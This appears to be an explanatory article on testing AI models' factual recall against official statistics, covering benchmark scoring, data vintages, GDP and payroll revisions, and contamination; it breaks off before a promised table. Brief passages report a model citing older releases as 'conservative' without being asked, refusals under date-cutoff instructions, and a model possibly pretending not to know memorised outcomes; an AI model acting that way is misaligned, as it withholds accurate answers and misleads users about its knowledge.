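# Official statistics and public records as benchmarks for the factual reliability of AI models

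## What official data are and what a factuality test needs from them

Official statistics are figures that a public body compiles and publishes under a stated method, such as a census count, an unemployment rate or a consumer price index. Governments have produced some of them for centuries (the United States has held a census every ten years since 1790), and courts, legislatures and businesses rely on them. In the past few years researchers have also used them to check large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These programs learn from very large bodies of text and can reply fluently to almost any question, but some of their replies are false. To measure how often, a researcher can ask a model for figures that a statistical office has published and compare its answers with the published values.

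The comparison matters in practice because a growing share of citizens, journalists and policymakers get official statistics from chatbots and AI assistants instead of the statistical offices' own websites, as the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies) observed in July 2026. Most published tests used models older than the current leaders (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4), and scores have changed quickly, so a result means little without the model's name and the test date.

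### How a short-answer test works

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. In a short-answer benchmark, each question comes with a gold answer, which the benchmark treats as correct. The model replies in its own words, so a grader has to decide whether "about 331 million" matches "331,449,281". With thousands of questions and dozens of models, researchers usually use a model grader, a second language model that grades each reply using the question and the gold answer.

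SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, set the pattern for later factuality tests. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how human annotators wrote its 4,326 questions. A second annotator answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the question was kept only if the two agreed. Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time and that someone could have found by the end of 2023. OpenAI's own models also had to get the question wrong in at least one of four attempts, so low scores on SimpleQA partly reflect this selection.

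The grader marks each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Not attempted" records abstention, when a model declines to answer instead of guessing. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies by hand and disagreed with the grader on two.

Ranking models on three separate counts is awkward, so the benchmark combines the counts into an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With c correct, i incorrect and n unanswered, F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n). In 2024 GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong and abstained on 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong and abstained on 35%. GPT-4o had the higher F-score, 38.4 against 35.0, but anyone copying figures into a report would probably prefer Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it made far fewer false statements.

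Under Wei and colleagues' F-score, a guess raises a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the model's current F-score. For GPT-4o in 2024, that threshold was about 19%. This is lower than the 50% confidence at which they concede that the F-score always rewards a guess.

A penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive to guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a 6,000-question benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for an incorrect answer and gives nothing for an abstention, on a scale from −100 to 100. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong, and the prompt states that abstaining is better than being wrong. At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every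 question would have come fourth. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, even though the new version had dropped questions that had become too easy.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reported that SimpleQA had wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions and heavy repetition, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the set to 1,000 questions. Both versions are still in use. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting frontier models for national use, includes the cleaned set among its factuality tests, while *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) uses the first 1,000 original questions and the original grading prompt. Google DeepMind has since introduced Humanity's First Exam,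 which measures how often a model answers easy questions correctly every time. The leading model scored 92.4%, according to Rojas (2026) in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

### The kinds of public data

Public bodies hold several kinds of material that could supply gold answers. A census tries to count everyone. A sample survey questions some households and scales the results up, which introduces sampling error. Administrative data are records that a public body keeps to do its work, such as birth registrations, court dockets or benefit rolls. Legal texts (statutes, regulations, judgments) have an authoritative wording that applies from a particular date. Reference tables list codes, physical constants and conversion factors.

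Figures for a single quantity can come from three of these. As Hartley, Perry and Rogers (2021) explain in *A Preliminary Analysis of U.S. and State-Level Results From the 2020 Census*, the U.S. Census Bureau counted the population in the 2020 census and planned a sample survey to estimate how many people the count had missed or wrongly included. It also built a separate estimate, called Demographic Analysis, from birth and death records, migration data and enrolment in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people.

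Official statistics appeal to benchmark builders because they come from the office that produced them. Wikipedia, which is among the sources for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, repeats what others have established. A statistical office takes responsibility for its figures, publishes its methods and issues new figures on a schedule. The United Nations' principles for official statistics also require offices to release them impartially, as the World Bank's *Fostering AI-Readiness and Responsible Redistribution of Official Statistics* (2025) notes. Official sources can also supply many answers at once. A single table in the paper by Hartley and colleagues gives three censuses' counts for the nation, its four regions, every state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, which makes 171 gold answers without a pair of annotators for any of them. Drawing so many questions from one table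 carries a risk, though, because they resemble each other at least as closely as the Colombian municipalities did.

### Five requirements

A good answer key needs one correct answer for each question, a known date, a known level of error, limited exposure in the models' training data, and permission to use it.

Questions with only one correct answer are harder to write than they seem. Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 finished SimpleQA questions to a third annotator and traced 28 mismatches to faults in the questions or gold answers, so they estimated the benchmark's error rate at about 3%. Some questions were ambiguous, and reputable sources disagreed on others. Narrowing the question usually solves the problem. Jackson and colleagues' question-generating software first produced "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", which several cases could answer, and then revised it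 to ask for the Privy Council case decided in 2020, which left only one. The Privy Council, in London, is the final court of appeal for some Commonwealth countries.

Dates matter more in questions about official statistics than in trivia questions. SimpleQA uses only facts that don't change over time, and its rules forbade adding "as of 2023" to a question because the result would sound contrived. Questions about official figures need a similar phrase. Each figure has a reference period, the date or span of time it describes, and a publication date, which can come months or years later. Many also have vintages, the versions that were current on successive dates as the statistical office revised its work. Offices revise economic series such as gross domestic product repeatedly.

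Official data can do better than an encyclopedia on known error, because statistical offices publish estimates of how far off their figures may be. The Census Bureau compares each census count with the population estimate it had carried forward from the previous census and calls the gap the "error of closure". In 2020 the gap was 4.5% for New Jersey and 0.6% for the nation, compared with 0.1% for the nation in 2010. Hartley and colleagues caution that such a gap may reflect error in the estimate as easily as error in the count. A benchmark that uses state figures could still use these gaps to set how close an answer has to be.

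A test of what a model has learned assumes that the fact appeared somewhere in its training text, but the test is contaminated if that text also included the benchmark's own questions and answers or the tables behind them. A common precaution is to keep some questions private and see whether models do better on the public ones. Artificial Analysis ran this check on 86 models in October 2026 and found an average difference of 0.2 points on its 200-point scale, so publishing questions seems to have done that benchmark little harm so far.

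A test can lose many questions for lack of permission to use their sources. Haas and colleagues dropped 809 questions because the source websites' access settings restricted AI companies' crawlers. Official data are attractive for such tests because they often carry open licences, though the terms vary.

### One question, several official answers

The U.S. Census Bureau has published several answers to a seemingly ideal test question, "What was the population of the United States in 2020?" Its *2020 Census Apportionment Results Delivered to the President* (2021) gives the census count for 1 April 2020 as 331,449,281 residents of the 50 states and the District of Columbia.

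In December 2020, before the 2020 census count was ready, the U.S. Census Bureau released estimates that started from the 2010 census and adjusted for births, deaths and migration. According to its *July 1, 2020 Estimates of Population and Housing Units* (2020), the Bureau treats any difference between these estimates and the count as error in the estimates. The difference for 1 April was a little over two million people. The Bureau's *2020 Census, Demographic Analysis (DA) and Population Estimates for April 1, 2020* lists the count alongside the low, middle and high figures from Demographic Analysis for the same day.

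The annual estimates refer to 1 July. A year after the census, the U.S. Census Bureau's *New Vintage 2021 Population Estimates Available for the Nation* (2021) reported 331,893,745 people in mid-2021, 392,665 more than a year earlier, which puts mid-2020 at 331,501,080. With every annual release, the Bureau revises the whole series back to the last census and archives the older vintages, according to its *State Population Totals and Components of Change*. In the 2025 vintage, the Bureau's *Growth in the U.S. Resident Population* gives a revised mid-2020 estimate of 331.6 million.

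| Series | Reference date | Population |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 census count | 1 April 2020 | 331,449,281 |
| Census count including Puerto Rico | 1 April 2020 | 334,735,155 |
| Vintage 2020 estimate | 1 April 2020 | 329,398,742 |
| Demographic Analysis, low | 1 April 2020 | 330,729,516 |
| Demographic Analysis, middle | 1 April 2020 | 332,601,184 |
| Demographic Analysis, high | 1 April 2020 | 335,513,627 |
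| Vintage 2021 estimate | 1 July 2020 | 331,501,080 |
| Vintage 2025 estimate | 1 July 2020 | 331.6 million |

Five details narrow the list to one figure. Naming the producer excludes figures from other organisations, such as the United Nations and the website Worldometer, which makes its own projections from United Nations data. Naming the series separates the census count from the figures of the Population Estimates Program and Demographic Analysis. The reference period separates April from July, and the vintage separates the 2021 figure from the 2025 one. The unit is what the number counts. The Bureau's "resident population" leaves out Puerto Rico, and the totals that decide how many seats each state gets in Congress add federal staff living overseas and their dependents (U.S. Census Bureau, 2021). A question with all five details might read: "According to the Census Bureau's Vintage 2021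 estimates, how many people were resident in the 50 states and the District of Columbia on 1 July 2020?" Its only answer is 331,501,080.

A factuality test also needs a tolerance, which is how far a numerical answer may lie from the gold answer and still count as correct. The original SimpleQA grader required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the gold answer. Under that rule, a model that answered that Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018 was wrong, because the gold answer was 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues instead wrote an acceptable range into each numerical gold answer, with no margin for small counts, roughly 1% for medium-sized quantities and roughly 5% for very large ones, such as very large populations. On the same 1,073 questions, this change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4.

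A 5% range around the 2020 census count runs from about 314.9 million to 348.0 million. It includes every figure in the table, but also the Bureau's July 2025 estimate of 341.8 million, so a model that confused the two years would be marked correct. A 1% range would exclude that estimate but still include the one for July 2022, 334.0 million. Rounding is also unreliable. If the gold answer were "331 million", the Vintage 2021 figure would be marked wrong because it is 1,080 people over the cutoff for rounding up to 332 million.

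How much error a grader should allow depends on whether the question is about the published figure or the world. "What did the 2020 census count?" has an exact answer, so the grader needs to allow only for rounding. The exact answer to "How many people lived in the United States on 1 April 2020?" is unknown, and the estimates in the Census Bureau's own Demographic Analysis span 4.8 million people, or about 1.4%. Benchmarks tend to use questions of the second kind but allow only the error appropriate to the first.

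Fully specified questions are also unlike the ones most people ask. On 28 February 2025, the World Bank asked several systems a more natural one: "What is the youth unemployment rate of Indonesia and Thailand?" Google's search engine gave three different answers within fifteen minutes, none with a year, and ChatGPT and the search service Perplexity gave others. The World Bank's database had 2023 rates of 13.1% for Indonesia and 4.5% for Thailand, from a model run by the International Labour Organization. Some of the disagreement arose because the question names no year or data series. But Google also made a clear error when it attributed to the World Bank a rate of 16.3% for Indonesia that is not in the Bank's online database. A careful reply to a loose question would give the source and the year. The grader for SimpleQA Verified gives no credit for either, because it is instructed to ignore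 anything beyond the direct answer that doesn't contradict the gold answer. Yet the OECD fears that AI systems will drop details such as the reference period and the revision note when they relay a figure.

### Recall and retrieval

The same question can test recall, where the model answers from what it learned in training without search or other tools, or retrieval, where it first looks the fact up in a document or database, or searches the web. A score is nearly impossible to interpret unless readers know which ability it measures.

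Models score much higher on SimpleQA with tools than without them. In September 2025, Haas and colleagues reported a best F-score of 55.6 without tools on their cleaned set, and near-perfect performance with tools. *HalluHard* (2026) cites 95.1% for GPT-5 with web search on the original questions. Since about 3% of the gold answers are faulty, the benchmark has almost no room left to measure improvement in models that use tools.

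Skill at recalling facts does not guarantee skill at finding them through search. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on recall and, separately, on search, using the same search engine for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second on recall, with 63.2% correct, and thirteenth on search, with 63.9%. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on recall and 73.2% on search. The two tests used different questions, so the gap between a model's two scores proves little, but it is hard to explain the change in rankings by the different questions alone. Newer models have since replaced all of these as the leaders.

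The two modes also fail in different ways on official figures. A model that recalls 329 million for the 2020 population may have learned the December 2020 estimates. A model that searches has access to the right number but can still pick the wrong table, an old vintage or a secondary source. In the World Bank's trial, Perplexity's figure for Thailand came from a newspaper article. Statistical offices revise their figures without deleting the old ones, so a search engine may return either version.

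Recall tests also have to allow for the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. Official releases make this easier because they are dated. The Census Bureau announced the 2020 census count on 26 April 2021 and had the 2025 vintage of its population estimates on its website by January 2026. A model whose training data ended in mid-2025 could have learned the first but not the second. Marking it wrong for giving the mid-2020 figure from an earlier vintage would measure only the age of its training data.

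## The Federal Reserve's test of US economic series

Population estimates come out once a year, so a question about them involves only a few vintages, but economic series change far more often. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested how well a language model recalls four economic series and which version of each it recalls. Crane and Soto work at the Federal Reserve Board, which governs the US central bank, and Karra works at Carnegie Mellon University. The paper appeared in the Board's discussion series but represents only its authors' views.

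The researchers tested how well Anthropic's June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data ended in April 2024, could recall quarterly figures going back to the 1940s. The series were growth in real GDP (the economy's output, adjusted for inflation), growth in industrial production, consumer price inflation and the unemployment rate. In each prompt, the researchers named a series and a quarter and asked for the value after all revisions. The model reasoned in writing before it answered, and a second model extracted the final number from the reply. The researchers asked each question ten times and compared the average answer with the official figure.

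Early versions of the prompt produced many ranges and refusals, so the researchers told the model always to give a single number. Its replies therefore include both recalled figures and guesses. When Crane and colleagues asked about the fourth quarter of 1945, the reply set the end of wartime production against returning consumer demand, estimated a range of −2% to −5%, and gave −3.5% as the answer. The model also gave figures for quarters as late as 2027, nearly three years past the end of its training data.

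Averaging ten answers hides some of the variation a user would see. The model's GDP answers for the same quarter had a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points. Setting the temperature (the parameter that controls how randomly a model picks its next word) to zero made almost no difference. Someone who asks once should expect somewhat larger errors than Crane and colleagues report.

### Accuracy by decade

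The errors below are root mean square errors in percentage points. The researchers squared each error, averaged the squares and took the square root, which gives large misses extra weight.

| Decade | GDP growth | Inflation | Unemployment | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 4.37 | 1.41 | 0.67 | 14.66 |
| 1950s | 3.68 | 1.46 | 0.36 | 13.45 |
| 1960s | 3.12 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 7.41 |
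| 1970s | 3.54 | 1.19 | 0.27 | 7.59 |
| 1980s | 2.36 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 5.25 |
| 1990s | 1.12 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 3.74 |
| 2000s | 1.28 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.77 |
| 2010s | 1.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 2.60 |

For the 2010s, the model's typical error was 0.07 points on unemployment, less than the 0.1-point precision of the published monthly rate, and 1.07 points on GDP growth. Part of the gap comes from the way the series are built. Unemployment moves slowly, and each inflation figure covers four quarters, three of which it shares with the previous figure. GDP growth is the change over a single quarter, stated at an annual rate, which multiplies both the change and any error in it by about four. The 1.07 points therefore amount to roughly a quarter of a point of growth in the quarter itself. A single tolerance for all four series would be too lax for unemployment or too strict for industrial production.

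The model tracked recessions and recoveries well but missed most quarter-to-quarter swings. It also overstated GDP growth by an average of about 0.3 percentage points in each decade from the 1980s on.

Crane and colleagues are cautious about attributing the larger errors in early decades to a shortage of text from before the internet, because the economy was also more volatile before the mid-1980s. A model that had learned only a smoothed average of growth would also have made larger errors in those years.

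Errors also roughly doubled for most of the series over the year before the April 2024 cutoff, though this finding is based on few observations. News reports mention a figure within hours, but the books and academic papers that discuss it appear months or years later, so the training data contain less about the final year. A benchmark that drops only the questions from after a model's cutoff will still include questions about that year, which the model answers less accurately.

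*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found more accurate recall of economic series than the Federal Reserve's test did, and Crane and colleagues suggest that the model or the prompt may explain the difference. The testers already called Claude 3.5 Sonnet "somewhat outdated" in June 2025, and the steep rise in AA-Omniscience scores since then suggests that a current model would do better on the same questions. But better recall would not settle which of several official figures counts as the right one.

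### Why the figures change

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, publishes its first or "advance" estimate about 30 days after a quarter ends, before much of the source material exists. Tax records and other comprehensive data can take months or years to arrive, and BEA (2026) notes that waiting for the Economic Census would mean one GDP figure every five years. BEA instead publishes early and revises the figures later. Second and third estimates follow at about 60 and 90 days, an annual update each September reopens at least the previous five years to revision, and a comprehensive update about every five years also changes definitions and methods.

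Between 2000 and 2024, estimates of real GDP growth changed by an average of 0.52 points between the first and third releases, though these revisions have become smaller since 2014. Later revisions are larger. BEA's *Comparisons of Revisions to Real GDP* (2023) covers 1996 to 2022 and gives the average difference between the advance estimate and the latest one as 1.2 points in its text and 1.3 in its table. That is equivalent to a root mean square of about 1.6 points, the measure used in the table above. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error against the revised figures was between 1.07 and 1.28 points in the three decades from 1990. The periods differ, and BEA's includes the large swings of the pandemic, but the revisions to the official figures were at least as large as the model's errors.

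BEA (2026) put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.5% in its first and second estimates, then raised it to 2.2% in the third, released with the annual update on 30 September. News stories with both numbers are now online and will presumably be in the training data of next year's models.

Some series are revised much more often than others. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) uses an archive of every published value and finds an average of 1.9 revisions for each unemployment figure, 5.0 for consumer prices, 10.3 for GDP and 12.9 for the number of jobs on company payrolls. The price revisions are very small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was most accurate on unemployment, then inflation, then GDP, so its accuracy was lower for series with more revisions. However, unemployment and inflation are also smoother than GDP, which could explain the ranking on its own.

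### A blend of first prints and revisions

To find out whether the model had learned the first prints of GDP or the revised figures, Crane and colleagues repeated the GDP questions with a prompt that asked for the value "as initially released". They took the first prints from an archive at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The model did better on first prints than on revised figures in four of the six decades they could compare. The difference was clear in the 2010s, when its typical error was 0.55 points on first prints and 1.07 on revised figures. Newspapers report first prints widely but hardly ever report revisions, so the training data may well favour first prints.

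The paper's main finding is that the model mixes the first-print and revised figures whichever one the prompt requests. Crane and colleagues asked the model for revised GDP growth in each of the 160 quarters from 1980 to 2019, then used a regression to find the weighted average of the two published figures that best matched its answers. If the answers had been the revised figures with some random error, the weight on the first print would have been near zero. It was 0.41, and the weight on the revised figure was 0.59. When the prompt asked for the first print, the weights were 0.66 on the first print and 0.34 on the revised figure.

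Suppose that BEA first put a quarter's growth at 2.0% and later revised it to 3.0%. The weights then predict these answers:

- asked for the revised figure: 0.41 × 2.0 + 0.59 × 3.0 ≈ 2.6%
- asked for the first print: 0.66 × 2.0 + 0.34 × 3.0 ≈ 2.3%

Both answers fail against both official values if the grader requires the exact figure, and they still fail if it accepts anything within 5% of the official value. A margin of half a percentage point would pass each answer to its own question, but it would also pass 2.5% as an answer to either, so the test could no longer distinguish the two versions.

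The data are noisier than the example suggests, and the model's answer in any one quarter was typically about 1.4 points away from the weighted average. The weights come from a version of the regression that forces them to add up to one. When Crane and colleagues drop that condition and allow a constant, the fit improves, because the constant absorbs the model's tendency to overstate growth in ordinary quarters. That version predicts about 3.1% and 2.8% for the same example. The first print has a substantial weight in both versions, so the evidence of blending doesn't depend on which one is used.

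Each data point is an average of ten replies, so the regression cannot show whether individual replies matched an official figure. An average of 2.6% could come from ten replies close to that number, or from six that gave the revised 3.0% and four that gave the first print of 2.0%. In the first case nearly every answer is wrong against both official values, while in the second every answer matches a figure that BEA published.

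Crane and colleagues find the result unsurprising, because a training corpus contains a great deal of text about GDP, and much of it has no clear date to show whether the writer was using the first print or a later revision. In their regression, the first print helps to predict the model's answer even when the revised figure is included. Adding it raises the share of variation explained from about 71% to 74%, a modest but statistically significant gain. A benchmark will therefore count as memory errors some answers that accurately recall a superseded figure.

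### Leakage from later quarters

Economists often ask a model to forecast as if it were some past date, then compare its forecasts with what happened. Both this exercise and questions about what a statistical office had reported by a certain date assume that the model can ignore what it learned about later periods. Crane and colleagues used a third set of GDP questions to check whether later data leaked into the model's answers. They again asked for the first print, and told the model not to use data for any later quarter.

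They then needed a measure of something nobody could have known at the time, so they used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running poll of economists. The difference between next quarter's actual growth and the forecasters' median prediction is a surprise, roughly the part of growth that was unforeseeable. If the model's answer for this quarter doesn't draw on later data, its error should be unrelated to next quarter's surprise. If the model is averaging neighbouring quarters together, higher-than-expected growth next quarter will pull up its answer for this one.

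A simple comparison showed no relationship between the model's errors and the surprises. A relationship appeared when the researchers controlled for growth in the current and two preceding quarters and for the forecasters' prediction. From 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, the model's answer for the current quarter was about 0.16 points higher for each point of upward surprise in the next quarter. From 1960 to 1989, it was 0.27 points higher. The relationship disappeared when a single regression covered the whole period, including the pandemic.

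Crane and colleagues call this "preliminary evidence" and say it is not decisive. If the model were mainly smoothing the true data, they would have expected a strong link even in the simple comparison. The test also assumes that the professional forecasters used all the information available at the time, and other research shows that they don't quite. A model with better judgement than the forecasters could have legitimately foreseen part of the surprise. Crane and colleagues reply that such a model would be unlikely to misremember the current quarter in a way that the same insight would have corrected, and that averaging over time is the likelier explanation. This is reasonable, but the evidence still depends on which controls and years the regression includes.

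Other results support this. When the researchers told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to forecast one quarter ahead from a past date, its errors for 1995 to 2019 were only modestly larger than when it could use everything it knew, and often a little smaller than the professionals' errors. For *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan (2026) collected ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation before the outcomes existed. Those forecasts were largely inaccurate and stale, whereas the ones ChatGPT produced for simulated past dates matched established methods. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) proposes a simpler check, in which a researcher gives the model the same statistics in two prompts and changes only the stated date of the forecast. If the forecast changes too, the model may be drawing on what it learned about the real period.

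### Release dates

The correct answer to a question about the latest figure on a given day also depends on when the statistical office releases its data. Crane and colleagues tested whether a model knew these release dates, using 13 monthly indicators over 60 weeks from 1 January 2014. For each day, they told the model to assume it was 5 p.m. and asked for the most recent month with published data.

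The model's release dates were usually accurate to within a few days, and most of its mistakes concerned days close to the release. For early January 2015, for instance, it answered that the December unemployment rate was already out. The report normally appears on the first Friday of the month, which would have been January 2, but that year it came out on January 9.

The researchers flagged a day for a series when more than half of the ten answers cited data that did not exist yet. No series had more than 7% of its days flagged, but at least one of the 13 series was flagged on 20.2% of days.

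The opposite mistake, citing an old release when a newer one was out, was more common. The model's written reasoning sometimes described its choice as "conservative", although nobody had asked for caution. So the researchers added an instruction to name the newer release whenever the model was at least 51% sure of it. Accuracy improved for construction spending but worsened for consumer prices, where the model now cited unpublished data more often. They found no wording that reduced both kinds of mistake.

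### The payroll revision for March 2025

Some revisions are large enough to reverse the correct answer to a question. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates the number of US payroll jobs from a monthly survey of employers, and revises each month's figure in the following two months as late replies come in. Once a year, it also replaces the March estimate with a nearly complete count, taken mostly from the unemployment insurance records that employers must file. Those records cover about 97% of the jobs in the survey's scope (BLS, 2025). BLS calls this a benchmark revision, which is unrelated to the benchmarks used to test AI models.

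The revision for March 2025 was unusually large, and BLS has published three figures for it. Its preliminary estimate in September 2025 cut the total by about 911,000 jobs (Fox Business, *US job growth through March revised lower by 911K*). The final cut, in BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026), was 862,000, or 0.5%, compared with an average revision of 0.2% over the previous ten years. With seasonal adjustment the cut was 898,000, and BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026) shows the March total falling from 159,275,000 to 158,377,000. The same release reduced job growth for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000.

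The June 2025 jobs figure shows the problem best. BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2025), published on 1 August, cut the month's gain from 147,000 jobs to 14,000, and five weeks later BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Highlights* (2025) revised it to a loss.

| Date of publication | Change in US jobs, June 2025 |
|---|---|
| July 2025 (first print) | +147,000 |
| 1 August 2025 | +14,000 |
| 5 September 2025 | −13,000 |
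| 11 February 2026 | −20,000 |

These revisions would barely affect a question about the total number of jobs, because the old and new totals for March 2025 differ by less than 0.6% and a 1% margin would accept either. They matter more for a question about the monthly change, where a model that learned the first published figure would get even the direction wrong. The revised direction is also uncertain for most months. BLS considers a monthly change statistically significant only at about 122,000 jobs or more, and in the revised series for 2025 only October, with a loss of 140,000, reaches that size. The question "Did the United States gain or lose jobs in June 2025?" therefore has a current official answer, but the survey is not precise enough to show whether that answer is true of the economy.

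BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) estimates the next revision, for March 2026, at only −79,000 jobs, and the final version is due in February 2027. A benchmark that copies payroll figures from the BLS website in December 2026 will probably have outdated gold answers within three months.

### Archives of past vintages

Two public archives let researchers tie a gold answer to a date. The Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, the source of the first prints in Crane and colleagues' test, stores snapshots of the major US series as they stood at successive dates. Researchers can download every vintage or, for some variables, a list of first, second and third releases. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis opened the other archive, ALFRED, in 2006 as the historical companion to its FRED database. The FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED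 do for you?* shows how to set an "as-of date" and see the data available on that day. Its example is the change in jobs for September 2017, which was first reported as a loss of 33,000 after two hurricanes and later revised to a gain.

With such an archive, a benchmark builder can add a publication date to the question. "According to the data BLS had published by 15 August 2025, how did the number of US payroll jobs change in June 2025?" has one answer, a gain of 14,000, which later revisions cannot make wrong. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) proposes a similar approach to forecasting, in which models forecast a named vintage of a series instead of an unspecified "true" value.

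The archives would also let a grader distinguish between kinds of wrong answer. A grader with every published version of a figure could record that an answer of +147,000 matches the first published figure, that −20,000 matches the February 2026 figure and that +60,000 matches nothing BLS ever published. The first answer is out of date and the last is invented, and users would want to know which kind of mistake a model tends to make. Archives cannot help where the statistical office published no figure, as with the October 2025 unemployment rate, because a government shutdown prevented BLS from collecting the data.

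Specifying a date in the question makes the correct answer clear but doesn't improve the model's recall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mixed the two versions of GDP even when the prompt clearly stated which one to give. Recall questions about a particular vintage will therefore be harder than ordinary ones, and a low score on them may reflect undated training text more than a lack of knowledge about the economy. A model with tools can look up the right vintage, but only if its request sets a past date, because FRED and ALFRED handle software requests at the same web addresses and return current figures by default.

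## Memorised statistics and tests that use unpublished figures

In tests by Crane and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could recall old GDP figures only because its training data contained them or text that discussed them. This is not a problem in a recall test, because a model that has learned the official unemployment table has the knowledge that the test measures.

A model may have learned the official table behind a benchmark, or it may have learned the benchmark's own questions and answers, for example from a public code repository. In the second case, it can score well without knowing the rest of the table. Researchers call both cases contamination, but only the second spoils a recall test. Keeping some questions private helps to tell the cases apart when all the questions come from one official table. A model that had learned the table would do about equally well on the public and private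 questions, while a model that had learned the benchmark would do better on the public ones. A model that repeats a typing error from the answer key almost certainly saw the benchmark.

Memorisation is a bigger problem in tests of forecasting and reasoning. For example, a model asked to predict 2022 inflation using only what people knew in 2021 can answer correctly without predicting anything if it has seen the official table or the benchmark's answers.

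### Recall before and after the knowledge cutoff

Lopez-Lira and colleagues measured how much of this knowledge the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had. Its training data ended in October 2023. They asked it for past values of seven US economic and financial series from January 1990 on. In the basic test, each prompt named only the series and the date. For GDP growth, inflation and two other series that agencies revise, they asked for the first published estimate and checked the answer against it. As a control, they asked the same questions about October 2023 to February 2025, which the training data did not cover.

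| Series | Average error before cutoff (points) | Average error after cutoff (points) | Correct side of threshold, before | Correct side of threshold, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 | 0.26 | 99% | 53% |
| Inflation | 0.04 | 0.38 | 98% | 47% |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.06 | 0.48 | 99% | 29% |
| GDP growth | 0.15 | 0.95 | 96% | 40% |

The threshold columns show how often the answer fell on the correct side of a fixed value, such as 4% for unemployment or 2.5% for GDP growth. The control period is short (17 months, and six quarters for GDP), but accuracy dropped sharply for every series.

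GPT-4o was even better on recent job figures. Its average error on the monthly change in payrolls rounded to 0.00% over the 108 months before the cutoff, so it gave the first published figure almost every time. It did not mix vintages, as Crane and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in its GDP answers. GPT-4o's average error on payrolls was 66% over the whole period since 1990 and 97% after the cutoff.

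### Instructions and masking

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o would ignore GDP growth data from after a false cutoff of December 2010 when told to. The instruction made no difference when it appeared only in the system message, where a developer sets standing instructions. GPT-4o correctly identified whether growth was above or below 2.5% in 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and in 98.0% of later quarters.

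When the user's message repeated the instruction, GPT-4o refused to answer for 38 of the 51 quarters after 2010, and only 69% of its 13 answers were on the correct side. The abstract's conclusion that such instructions "fail to prevent recall-level accuracy" fits the first version of the test but is too strong for the second. A test on the S&P 500 share index supports the conclusion better. The user's message told the model to use nothing later than the previous day, yet its average error was 0.8% before the real cutoff and 17.2% after it.

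Lopez-Lira and colleagues also argue that no instruction could solve the problem. A researcher who asks for a forecast as of 2010 wants the answer that a model trained only on text up to 2010 would give, but sees only the answer of a model trained on later text as well. The model may have remembered the outcome whether its answer is right or wrong, since it could have pretended not to know. Any answer is therefore compatible with any forecast the 2010 model might have made, and they conclude that the answer carries no information about that forecast.

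The proof makes no assumption about how accurate forecasters can be, but in practice everyone makes one. It is hard to believe that forecasting could produce 98% accuracy, so that result is good evidence of memorisation. The argument is a bigger problem for moderate scores, such as 69% on 13 quarters, which could come from modest skill, partial memorisation or both.

Masking, the other common remedy, removes names, dates and figures from a text to stop the model from connecting it with what happened next. In masked transcripts of company earnings calls, GPT-4o still named the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in 31% of calls by smaller firms. It identified dates less reliably, finding the exact quarter for 93% of Apple's calls but only about 1% of Microsoft's. Single masked headlines revealed much less, with 7.5% of guesses correct for the largest companies against 1.4%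 by chance.

A masked economic series would probably be easier to recognise than these company documents. For example, a monthly rate that jumps from about 4% to nearly 15% is almost certainly US unemployment in the spring of 2020.

### Forecasts made in real time

In *ChatMacro*, Alam and colleagues avoided these problems by asking for figures that had not yet been published. Every hour from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, without internet access, for US consumer price inflation in the current month and each of the next twelve. For comparison, they gave the same model nearly the same prompt with past dates, from January 2019 to April 2024, and told it to use only information available on the stated date. They sent these simulated questions in October 2025, after the figures had been published.

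They compared the forecasts for the current month with those of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, which publishes a daily estimate of inflation before the official release. The errors below are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

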